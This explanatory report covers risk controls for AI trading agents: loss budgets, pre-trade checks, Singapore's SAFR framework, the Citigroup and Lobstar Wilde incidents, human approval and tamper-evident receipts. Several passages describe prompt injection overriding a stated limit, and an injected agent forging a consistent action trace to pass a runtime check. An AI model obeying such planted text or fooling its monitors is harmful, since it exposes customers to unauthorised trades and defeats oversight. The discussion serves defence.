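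Telling the agent how much of its budget is left is also useful. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety research on agents in general, include a budget among the things an agent receives before it plans, along with its goals and constraints. The budget can cover money, time, energy or the amount of text the model processes. An agent that knows it has $200 left can choose one purchase instead of submitting ten and having nine refused. The broker still uses its own figure to decide whether an order passes.

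### What the log should contain

The risk-budget log records how the free amount changed and why. For the example account, part of one day's log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Budget used, before and after | Limit in force | Prices used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:31:04 | Agent submits order A, a $5,000 purchase; broker reserves $150 | $1,800 → $1,950 | $2,000, version 1 | Exchange feed, 10:31:03 |
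| 10:31:05 | Agent submits order B, a $5,000 purchase; broker refuses it because only $50 is free | $1,950 → $1,950 | $2,000, version 1 | Exchange feed, 10:31:04 |
| 10:52:40 | Venue confirms cancellation of order A; broker releases $150 | $1,950 → $1,800 | $2,000, version 1 | Exchange feed, 10:52:39 |
| 11:15:00 | Prices fall 3%; use exceeds the budget by $382; broker blocks purchases | $1,800 → $2,382 | $2,000, version 1 | Exchange feed, 11:14:59 |
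| 11:15:02 | Venue confirms cancellation of the two earlier orders; broker releases $300 | $2,382 → $2,082 | $2,000, version 1 | Exchange feed, 11:15:01 |
| 11:40:10 | Customer raises the limit to $2,500 from tomorrow; reason given: "market has overreacted" | $2,082 → $2,082 | $2,000, version 1; version 2 from tomorrow | Exchange feed, 11:40:09 |

The version number lets a reviewer judge each order against the limit that applied at the time. Without it, someone checking the account a week later would see a limit of $2,500 and might conclude that the 11:15 entry was not a breach. A version should cover the stress percentages and the formula as well as the dollar amount, because cutting the stress from 3% to 2% lets the agent buy 50% more without changing the $2,000 limit.

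The source and time of the prices matter because a correct calculation on old data gives a wrong answer. Wee gives an example from purchasing in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*. A company lets an agent place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers, and the agent checks a live register before each one. An update meant to reduce delays then lets it rely on the approval status stored when the supplier joined. Months later the agent sends a £40,000 order, still within its spending limit, to a supplier that the company has since removed from the register. In the trading example, a price feed that froze at 11:00 would leave recorded use at $1,800 after the 3% fall, and the next $5,000 purchase would pass. The log would show an old timestamp next to the order. Better still, the broker could refuse purchases when its prices are more than, say, a minute old.

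The last entry in the table deserves the most attention because people are tempted to raise a loss limit on the day they are about to hit it, when it is most useful. A sensible rule lets reductions take effect immediately but delays increases until the next trading day. The daily loss limit is also a term of the signed authorisation record, so the customer must sign again to approve the increase, and the agent must not be able to raise the limit itself. In a firm, the entry should name the person who approved the change. iProUP's *Los agentes de IA ya mueven plata en bancos y cripto* (2026) lists a record linking each transaction to the responsible person among the controls that regulators want.

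Refused orders are easy to leave out of an order log because no money moves. But thirty refusals in an hour may mean that the agent has misunderstood its budget, or that someone is using it to find out where the limit is, and a log of only completed trades would show no sign of either.

Many firms may have limits on paper without tracking them. iProUP reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 80% of firms used AI agents in live operations, although only 2% described theirs as highly autonomous. About 94% had internal AI policies, but only about half monitored their systems continuously or at regular intervals. The survey covers all uses of agents in finance, so the figures for firms that let agents trade could be quite different.

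### Exposure that builds up over many transactions

Paul Boots, a senior director at Dubai's crypto regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), argues that an agent can exceed its authority through a series of steps that are each valid. In iProUP's account of his argument, a cap of $25,000 per transaction is not enough if the agent can make dozens of transfers in a row or pledge assets as collateral. For example, thirty transfers of $25,000 would each be within the cap but would move $750,000 in total.

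Boots cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes in 2012. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* puts the damage at more than four million erroneous orders and over $460 million, or roughly $115 an order. A limit on the running total of losses would have stopped this, provided that the software refused new orders once the total reached the limit, but no plausible limit on the loss from a single order would have. Digital Bytes draws a similar lesson for AI agents. It would give them a fixed sum to manage, as some Roman masters did with their slaves, but it considers a capped wallet insufficient and says the owner should add limits on cumulative exposure, approved counterparties and price tolerances.

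Borrowing can multiply exposure through steps that each look modest. Suppose a crypto lending service lends 60% of the value of any tokens that a customer pledges. An agent pledges $10,000 of tokens, borrows $6,000 and buys more tokens with it. It pledges those, borrows $3,600, buys again, and then repeats the cycle with a loan of $2,160. It now holds $21,760 of tokens, although no transaction was larger than the first. If it kept going, its holdings would approach:

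$10,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $25,000

If a customer with $10,000 borrows another $15,000 to buy $25,000 of tokens, a 3% price fall would lose them $750 instead of $300. If the lender sells the collateral once the debt exceeds 70% of its value, a fall of just over 14% would trigger the sale. A customer who had bought $10,000 of tokens without borrowing could have waited for the price to recover.

Perpetual futures, crypto contracts that track a price and have no expiry date, can create the same problem in one step. An agent might put up $5,000 of margin, the deposit that secures the contract, and take on a $50,000 position. A spending cap would count only the $5,000, but a 3% fall in price would cost $1,500. The budget therefore has to apply the stress to the full $50,000. It should also allow for what Zhu and Cai call discontinuous liquidation, in which the exchange closes the position when the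 margin runs short, making the loss permanent even if the price recovers an hour later.

"As much as the exchange allows" is a bad borrowing limit, because the exchange's terms can change. *Dubai's VARA imposes margin, governance, and disclosure rules on crypto trading* (The Block, 2026) reports that rules VARA published in March 2026 let the regulator adjust margin requirements for crypto trading. If those requirements rose, an agent already borrowing the maximum would have to find more collateral or sell.

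Pledging and lending assets also create risks that a log of trades would not show. iProUP describes a case in which one of a company's agents seeks the highest return while another looks after its cash reserves. Both do their jobs correctly, but together they leave the company unable to meet a margin call, a demand for more collateral. Suppose the company owns $100,000 of bonds. If the first agent pledges $70,000 of them to earn extra income and the second counts on $50,000 for emergencies, only $30,000 is available when the call comes. Lending out shares has a similar effect, since their value still appears in the account but the agent may be unable to sell them until the borrower returns them.

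The remedy is a single ledger that covers every agent using the same money and counts transfers, loans and pledges as well as orders. This is harder when several brokers hold the money, because none of them can calculate the total.

### Choosing the numbers

A risk budget should start with the amount the principal can afford to lose, and the other limits can follow from it. In the example, the customer could bear a loss of $8,000 over the 90 days. With a daily limit of $2,000, losing that much would take at least four days, as long as the daily limit holds, which gives the customer time to step in. A fund at its $20,000 limit would have to fall 10% in a day to use up the daily budget by itself. All of these numbers are judgements, and a customer who needs the money in January should choose smaller ones.

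In a firm, this choice belongs to people who don't earn a bonus from the agent's profits. SmartStream (2026), which sells software to financial firms, quotes one contributor's summary as "the agent stays autonomous within the box, and risk owns the box". A private customer depends on the settings the platform offers. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that Robinhood offers spending controls and limits on the assets an agent can use, in addition to the separate account. DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* reports that Coinbase's wallets for agents let developers set spending and rate limits. These settings restrict how much money the agent can use and how fast, but they aren't tied directly to how much it has lost. That may be enough for a small account, because without borrowing the customer can't lose more than the deposit, but that limit gives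 little protection to a customer with $100,000 in the account.

Basing the remaining limits on recent price moves can make them far too loose. Suppose the customer allows any holding whose 95% VaR is under $1,000. During a calm spell, the funds' daily returns have a standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical daily move) of 0.6%. If returns follow a bell curve, the 95% VaR is 1.645 standard deviations, or about $990 on a $100,000 account, so the agent may invest all of it. If the standard deviation then triples to 1.8%, the VaR of the same holdings rises to about $2,960 without the agent making a trade. A one-day fall of 3% or more would be expected about once in 14,000 years at the calm standard deviation, but about once a month at the new one.

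Simulated trading results have the same weakness and some of their own. A customer might run the agent on past data, find that its worst drawdown was $3,000, and conclude that an $8,000 limit is generous. Zhu and Cai warn that language models can recall financial facts from their training data in ways that look like forecasts. An agent whose model recalls a crash may sell before it in the simulation, which would understate its worst drawdown. Simulations can also understate losses by omitting transaction costs, or by including only securities that still exist today, which leaves out failed companies and some of the largest losses. The second error is called survivorship bias. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested systems that made trades and then measured the results. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs, and only 48 reported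 controls for survivorship bias.

One partial fix is to raise the stress when recent volatility is high but never let it fall below a floor. The stress might be the larger of 3% and three times the recent standard deviation. In the calm spell this gives 3%, since three times 0.6% is 1.8%. In the rough one it gives 5.4%, which cuts the most the account could hold in funds from about $66,700 to about $37,000. The drawback is that the limit tightens after prices have already fallen. Forcing the agent to sell then could lock in the losses, so it may be better to apply the tighter limit only to new purchases.

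Even the floor should come from bad periods rather than an average one. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects the firms it regulates to understand which controls they need in stress situations as well as in real time, The Paypers reports. By that standard, 3% is mild, since American shares fell about 12% on 16 March 2020. An account with $66,700 in those shares, the most the 3% rule allows, would have lost about $8,000 that day, the customer's entire drawdown limit. Using 12% instead would have prevented this, but it would also have kept all but about $16,700 of the account in cash on every ordinary day. Few customers would accept that, so losses will probably always exceed a workable daily budget on some days.

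## Checking each order before it is sent

The $20,000 fund limit and the $2,000 daily budget have no effect unless a program compares each order with them and can refuse it. In the example account, the broker's pre-trade check does this after the agent writes an order and before a venue receives it. A well-designed agent would run the same tests itself to avoid sending orders that would be refused, but the broker can't rely on the agent's tests.

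### Why the check runs outside the model

Suppose the customer only tells the agent "never put more than $20,000 in one fund". The model can misread this, for instance by applying the limit to each purchase instead of the total holding. It can also lose the instruction. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, so the surrounding software may shorten or drop the earlier part of a long session, and the same can happen after a crash. A prompt injection can also override the instruction, for instance with a false message that the customer has lifted the limit for today.

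A fixed rule avoids these problems because the program that applies it never reads the planted text and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The program adds the current holding, any pending purchases and the new order, and rejects the order if the total exceeds $20,000.

The rule must also use data that the agent can't alter. If the agent reports a holding of $2,000 when the account has $19,000 in the fund, even a sound rule will approve another $5,000. The check should therefore take holdings from the broker's records and prices from a market feed.

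Some developers add a second language model to review the first one's orders. It may detect problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a purchase that makes no sense given the account's purpose. But it may also read the same planted text as the first model and be misled by it. It is safer if the second model can refuse an order or refer it to a person, but cannot approve one that a fixed rule has refused.

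### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Its goal was to turn this into $1 million. Pash wrote in a post introducing the project, quoted by HODL FM, that he had told the agent to "make no mistakes". Strangers then created a memecoin named after the agent (a memecoin is a token based on a joke or a following), and the agent came to hold a large amount of it.

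Two days later a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, as SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes. The agent sent him all its memecoins. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, the agent wrote that it had meant to send four dollars.

Reports disagree about the gift's value and the cause of the mistake. SolanaFloor values the gift at roughly $441,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives about $250,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the mistake to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left the wallet working, so the agent mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. Sikder instead reports that a software error sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. The intended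 gift would then have been about $250, which doesn't fit the agent's "four dollars", and the multiplied number is unlikely to have equalled the whole holding by chance. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence.

Fortunately, the choice of rule doesn't depend much on which account is right:

| Fixed rule | Would it have stopped the transfer? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss limit | Perhaps not, because a gift may not count as a trading loss | Misses assets that leave without a trade |
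| At most $100 per transfer | Yes, with a reliable price | A new memecoin may not have one |
| At most 1% of a holding per transfer | Yes, using only the wallet's balance | 100 transfers in a row would still remove 63% |
| Transfers only to listed addresses | Yes, unless the stranger's address was on the list | Also blocks small gifts to strangers |

The first row shows a gap in the example authorisation record. Loss calculations exclude withdrawals, so an agent could give away the entire account and the record would show no loss.

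The simplest solution is to give a trading agent no power to send assets out of the account. The agent needs to exchange one holding for another, which doesn't require paying strangers. An owner who wants the agent to hand out tips can put a small sum in a separate wallet.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that sets out a general design for such checks. MAS wrote it with banks and technology companies, and it is available on the MAS website (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). "Runtime" means while the software is operating, as opposed to during testing before release.

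SAFR is neither regulation nor supervisory guidance, so a bank breaks no rule by ignoring it. Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that SAFR doesn't predict what future guidance will contain.

Financial firms already test models before release and audit transactions afterwards. SAFR adds a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* contrasts traditional oversight, which concentrates on the model, with this checkpoint, which assesses each proposed action under current conditions. A model that passed every test before release may still propose a bad sale months later.

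The agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, describes two of its fields. One gives the type, scope and details of the action, and the other, the action trace, lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. For the $8,000 sale of the emerging-markets fund, with shares trading at $40, the envelope might contain:

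| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Sell 200 shares of the emerging-markets fund for at least $39.80 each |
| Reason | Overnight news suggests a rough week for emerging markets |
| Action trace | Read two news articles, requested one price, looked up the account's holdings |

Four components then process the envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes them as follows:

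1. **Agent identity** matches the proposal to a registered agent. This happens before any other test, so a program that merely claims to be the customer's agent gets no further.
2. **The controls repository** is the firm's rulebook. It combines company policy, regulation, product rules and the mandates that users provide, which is where the example customer's $20,000 limit would go.
3. **The disposition engine** tests the action against the relevant controls and decides what happens to it.
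4. **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals tampering. According to Boksic, an entry contains the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took.

The disposition engine has four possible decisions. In the example account, they might work like this:

| Proposed order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell $4,000 of the emerging-markets fund | Auto-execute | Within every limit |
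| Sell $4,500 of the same fund, the agent's 30th order on a day when it usually places three | Observe: the order goes through with a flag for monitoring | Within every limit but unusual |
| Sell $8,000 of the same fund | Escalate to a person | Above the $5,000 approval threshold |
| Buy $12,000 of a bond fund | Deny | Above the $10,000 maximum |

"Observe" is a weak response for trading because the flagged order still executes. It can warn someone about the next order but can't undo the flagged one.

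Boksic lists five factors that determine how strict the engine should be: whether the action can be reversed, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Reversibility does little to distinguish one trade from another, since almost no completed trade can be reversed. In a private trading account, strictness depends mostly on the amount of money and how unusual the order is. Judging whether an order is unusual requires a history of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have.

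SAFR includes two kinds of control. Some are fixed tests, such as exposure limits, and no explanation should get an order past these limits, even if it is convincing and true. Others judge the quality of the evidence or the integrity of the envelope, and often produce a probability rather than a definite answer. These are easier to fool because the agent supplies the material. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but consistent action trace. For example, the envelope might cite a news article that the agent never opened. Boksic recommends comparing the trace with an independent record of the agent's requests. His company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sensible anyway.

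Firms can install SAFR by building agents that produce the envelope themselves or by placing a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their outgoing requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. A retail broker doesn't control the code of an outside agent, so the gateway is the realistic choice. However, the gateway may receive an order to sell 200 shares without the reason for it.

There is little evidence yet of how well SAFR works for trading. It covers agents that submit trading orders, but the use cases MAS reports are payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. JPMorganChase, a contributor to the paper, has told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that it is adapting its own governance to AI agents. The bank lists practices such as enforcing controls at runtime, giving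 agents the least access they need and escalating higher-risk actions. It says it is building this framework now to prepare for more advanced agents.

### Binding rules in the United States and Europe

The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to American broker-dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar electronic market, including when they pass on customers' orders. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for the customer or capital limit for the firm. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, apparent duplicates, and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. The broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with a narrow exception for arrangements between broker-dealers. A broker therefore can't leave them to the customer's software, such as an AI agent.

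The European Union regulation known as RTS 6 requires investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading to set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send to a venue. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches it off until a member of staff turns it back on. Firms that give clients direct electronic access to a venue must also apply pre-trade controls to those clients' orders.

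If a firm's controls block an order, RTS 6 allows the firm to send it only as a temporary measure in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. Under SAFR, by comparison, each institution decides which controls to put in its repository.

| | SAFR | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding US rule | Binding EU regulation |
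| Whom it binds | Nobody; written for financial institutions | Broker-dealers with market access | Investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading |
| Main checks | The agent's identity and authority, and the firm's own controls | Credit and capital limits, wrong prices and sizes, duplicates, restricted securities | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated executions, the firm's risk limits |
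| Customer's personal limits | Included if the firm enters them | No general duty to apply them | No general duty to apply them |

The American rule covers orders from any kind of software, including AI agents, but it applies only to securities, so trades in many crypto tokens fall outside it. European law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines features such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with limited or no human intervention. An agent that can trade without its owner's approval seems to fit that definition, but one whose owner considers every order might not.

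The last row of the table matters most to the example customer. A broker could comply with Rule 15c3-5 and still let the agent put $50,000 into one fund, because the customer has the money and the size isn't obviously an error. The binding rules mainly protect the market and the broker, so whether the customer's own $20,000 limit is enforced depends on what the broker offers.

### Citigroup's error of May 2022

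The rules also leave firms a lot of freedom to choose their limits. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of share-index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

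The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the number looked right. One field on the screen normally displayed the order's value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1. The field showed minus 58 million, which matched the figure the trader expected for a sale. The trader didn't check the other fields, which displayed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, all together without reading the full list. A final confirmation gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

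| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's intended sale | – | $58 million |
| Orders created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
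| Shares sold before the cancellation | – | $1.4 billion |

The trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after they started to execute. By then Citigroup had sold 24 times the intended amount and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%.

Both regulators identified the missing control as a hard block on the total value of a basket of orders. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and its limit was $4 billion at the time of the error. The London desk had only a soft block at $100 million. The order triggered it, but the price feed was missing, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "Wave notional" means the total value of the basket. This warning was at the bottom of the list of 711 messages.

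Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block in London eleven days later. That would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would still allow a sale almost 70 times larger than the trader intended. A trading desk's limit has to leave room for its largest legitimate order, so it can't catch every mistake in a small one. The example account's owner, however, can set a maximum of $10,000 without blocking anyone else's trades.

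The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines were reduced by 30% because Citigroup settled. The FCA found that Citigroup had breached rules including the one that requires effective systems to prevent erroneous orders. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its own algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

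The case didn't involve an AI model, but parts of it apply directly to agents. A check that can't find a price should refuse the order, because a missing price doesn't show that the order is small. The same limits should apply on every route to the market. Citigroup had a hard block that compared orders with a share's usual daily trading volume, but only for orders that bypassed its trading algorithms. The FCA concluded that the same block on orders sent through the algorithms would have cancelled the whole basket. A retail broker would make the same mistake if it enforced the $10,000 maximum in its app but not on orders that arrive through an outside agent's connection.

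### Asking a person to approve an order

The $8,000 sale is above the $5,000 threshold, so the customer has to approve it. A message such as "May I reduce your emerging-markets exposure?" isn't good enough, because a "yes" could cover almost any sale. The approval should apply to one exact order:

1. The broker's software runs the fixed checks first, so the customer never has to consider an order that would fail anyway.
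2. It fixes the terms: sell 200 shares of the emerging-markets fund, for at least $39.80 each, by 10:40. It then calculates a hash of these terms.
3. It shows the terms to the customer on a screen that the agent can't alter. The customer's approval includes the hash.
4. Just before sending the order, the software calculates the hash again, repeats the checks and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes 200 shares to 210, or changes the fund, the price limit or the expiry, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. The check allows no small changes because a 5% tolerance, for example, would let a manipulated agent add 5% to every approved order. The price limit already provides the flexibility an order needs. The sale can go through at any price from $39.80 up, so the customer knows that selling all 200 shares will bring in at least $7,960 before costs.

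Marking the approval as used prevents the agent from sending the same order twice and selling $16,000 in total. The checks need repeating because the account may have changed while the customer was deciding. An approval permits the order but shouldn't override the other limits.

Waiting for approval can cost money. If the fund falls 3% while the customer is in a meeting, the unsold $8,000 loses $240. If the customer doesn't answer, the order should expire, because the customer hasn't agreed to it. A customer who worries about selling too late can give the agent advance permission for certain sales, such as moving up to $10,000 a day from share funds into cash. The agent could misuse this permission by selling at a bad moment, but it couldn't use it to buy something riskier.

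The system also needs a rule for what the agent may do while it waits. Sato's Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard, with no official status) describes a pending state that restricts the agent until a person decides. The possible decisions include approval, approval with constraints, redirection, deferral and termination. If the example customer replies "sell, but only 150 shares", the broker should create a new order with a new hash instead of letting the agent edit the old one.

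Frequent requests create a different problem, because few people would keep reading them carefully. If the customer spent ten seconds approving each of the 2,400 orders that the example record allows, it would take almost seven hours over the three months. Citigroup's trader was a professional, but clicked "OK" even though the screen correctly showed a total of $196 billion.

A broker can send customers fewer approval requests by asking only about large or unusual orders and by combining related orders into one request. If the agent wants to sell six funds, the customer could see one screen with the total at the top, followed by the exact terms of each sale. The broker has to calculate the total from its own figures and shouldn't mix it with minor warnings.

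Existing systems for referring decisions to people may be too loose for approving trades. Boksic quotes SAFR's description of current practice as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A trading approval needs both. The broker could also record how long each request stayed on the screen. If a customer has approved fifty orders in a row in under two seconds each, the approvals probably add little protection, and the broker should rely on the fixed limits.

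## Issuing receipts and keeping logs that show tampering

Anyone who disputes an executed order has to rely on what the agent, the customer and the broker recorded at the time. A transaction receipt, which is still only a proposal for agents' orders, would collect those records for a single order. A tamper-evident log would store the receipts so that later changes to them could be detected.

### A receipt for a $5,000 order

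Suppose that on 8 December 2026 the example agent buys $5,000 of a short-term government bond fund. A complete receipt might look like this:

| Content | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Version 1 of the customer's signed record, with its hash | Broker |
| Agent and model version | The registered agent; the model version its operator has declared | Agent's operator |
| Data used | One news article and two price requests, each with a time and a hash | Agent; the broker can confirm the price requests |
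| Proposed order | Buy 100 shares at no more than $50.00 each, today only; sent at 10:14:02.118 | Agent |
| Check results | Passed: listed fund; $17,000 in the fund afterwards; 7th order of the day; $1,350 of the $2,000 budget used | Broker |
| Approval | None needed, because the order does not exceed $5,000 | Broker |
| Broker's reply | Accepted at 10:14:02.131, with an order number | Broker |
| Fill | 60 shares at $49.98 and 40 at $49.99 | Venue, through the broker |
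| Fees | $1.00 commission; total cost $4,999.40 | Broker |
| Signatures | One on the proposal, one on the whole receipt | Agent; broker |

The last column is included because a record's reliability depends on its source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone has named the records that would settle it and who writes each one. By that standard, the model version is the weakest entry in the table because the broker can't check it for itself.

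*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a general design for recording agents' actions, has counterparts to most of these fields. Its records cover the proposed action, the rules applied, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the data and software behind it, and any delegation from another agent. There is no settled format, however. Gong found no common standard for this kind of evidence, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) lists several draft receipt formats, including one for financial trading.

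A shared format matters because a hash depends on the exact characters in a file. If one program writes the price limit as "50" and another as "50.00", the hashes differ and a genuine receipt looks altered. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with an encoding that allows only one way to write each value.

When an order takes minutes to fill, or a venue later cancels a trade that was obviously an error, the broker should add a new entry that refers to the earlier one and leave the earlier one unchanged.

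### Proposal, approval and execution

The $8,000 sale of the emerging-markets fund needed the customer's approval, so its receipt has to show separately that the agent proposed to sell 200 shares, that the customer approved that exact order, and that the venue matched it. These are separate facts because a customer can refuse a proposal, and an approved order can expire if nobody will pay $39.80. If a buyer takes only 120 of the 200 shares, a receipt marked only "completed" overstates the sale by 80 shares, or about $3,200.

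The record of execution has to come from the broker or the venue, because an agent has only the messages it received. It can lose the connection before the fill confirmation arrives. It can also mistake "order accepted" for "order filled", and might then report a sale that never happened and plan its next purchases around cash the account doesn't have.

Approvals need an independent record too. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, a firm's policy lets its agent email a document to an outsider only after a person has approved the recipient and the attachment. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email in the chat window, and the mail gateway shows that it was sent. But the server that issues approvals has no record of approving that email. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, whatever the user meant by the click. In trading, a "yes" typed into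 a chat with the agent should likewise not count as approval until the broker has its own record of it.

### Linking receipts in a hash chain

A hash chain makes each receipt depend on all the earlier ones. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, it works like this:

1. The broker's software hashes receipt 1 and gets 7a3f.
2. It joins 7a3f to receipt 2, hashes the two together and gets c219.
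3. It joins c219 to receipt 3, hashes those and gets 04be, which is now the log's latest hash.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, uses essentially this formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is receipt number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

Suppose someone later changes a price in receipt 2 from $49.98 to $49.89. Receipt 2 no longer produces the hash c219, so 04be and every hash after it are wrong too. A reviewer who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at receipt 2. Removing a receipt or swapping two also breaks the chain.

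The hash chain alone does not reveal tampering with the final receipt, because no later hash depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log at ten positions, the chain alone revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry.

Privacy law may entitle a customer to have personal data erased, but erasing a receipt would break the links in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the private contents and leaving the rest of each record in place. The operator can then erase the contents and the chain still verifies.

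### Proving that one receipt belongs to the log

A chain is slow to use as proof. To show that receipt 400,000 belongs to a log of a million, the broker would have to supply all 600,000 later receipts, many of them other customers' business. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter. For eight receipts:

1. The software hashes each receipt, giving h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving h12, h34, h56 and h78.
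3. It does the same with those four, giving h1234 and h5678.
4. It joins the last two and hashes them, giving a single hash called the root.

Suppose the customer holds receipt 3 and a trustworthy copy of the root. The broker supplies the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The customer hashes receipt 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the root, receipt 3 was in the log when the broker calculated the root, and nobody has changed it since.

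Doubling the number of receipts adds only one hash to the proof:

Hashes needed = log₂(number of receipts), rounded up

A proof for a log of a million receipts needs at most 20 hashes, because log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.93. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes. The 2,400 orders that the example record allows would need 12 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes.

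The proof contains only hashes, not other customers' receipts. But a receipt has few unknowns, so a customer could still discover another's order by hashing every plausible one until a hash matched. Adding a long random number to each receipt before hashing it prevents this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two methods. They build a tree for every 100 events and chain each root to the previous one, so a missing batch shows up as a broken link.

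### Why an outside party should hold the latest hash

The methods above rely on a trustworthy copy of the latest hash or root. A broker that controls the whole log could change receipt 2, recalculate every later hash and present a chain that still verifies. It could also keep two versions of the log, one for the customer and one for an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs within its own systems still requires trust in the operator.

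The remedy is for the broker to send its latest hash regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or the customer. If the broker sends a hash at 11:00, it can't rewrite any earlier entry without changing that hash. Entries made after 11:00 remain unprotected until the broker sends the next one. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, none of the local methods detected a second version of the log, but comparison with hashes held outside the broker detected it at all ten positions they tried.

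Even a lodged hash doesn't prove an entry was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the software around a coding agent and then made that software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had altered the records after the software wrote them.

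It also doesn't prove that every event was logged. Dai and colleagues found that one widely used coding tool, run as released, accidentally dropped some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 runs, and the records showed no sign of a gap. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator, but this can only be true of entries that reached the log. If an agent sold a fund through a second connection that writes no receipts, the sale would be missing from the log but the chain would still be intact.

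### Choosing where to keep the log

| Storage | Cost | Privacy | Speed | What the broker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database | Lowest, since the broker already has one | Data stay with the broker | Fastest | Change or delete a record without trace |
| Write-once storage | Higher, because nothing can be deleted early | Data stay with the broker, but erasure is hard | Fast | Leave a record out, or store a false one |
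| Independently witnessed log | Low, plus any fee for the witness | The witness sees only hashes | Microseconds per entry; the witness can confirm later | Rewrite entries made since the last lodged hash |
| Public blockchain | From a few dollars to thousands per 100,000 entries | Anyone can see the hashes and their timing, permanently | Microseconds per entry; the network confirms later | Rewrite entries made since the last published hash |

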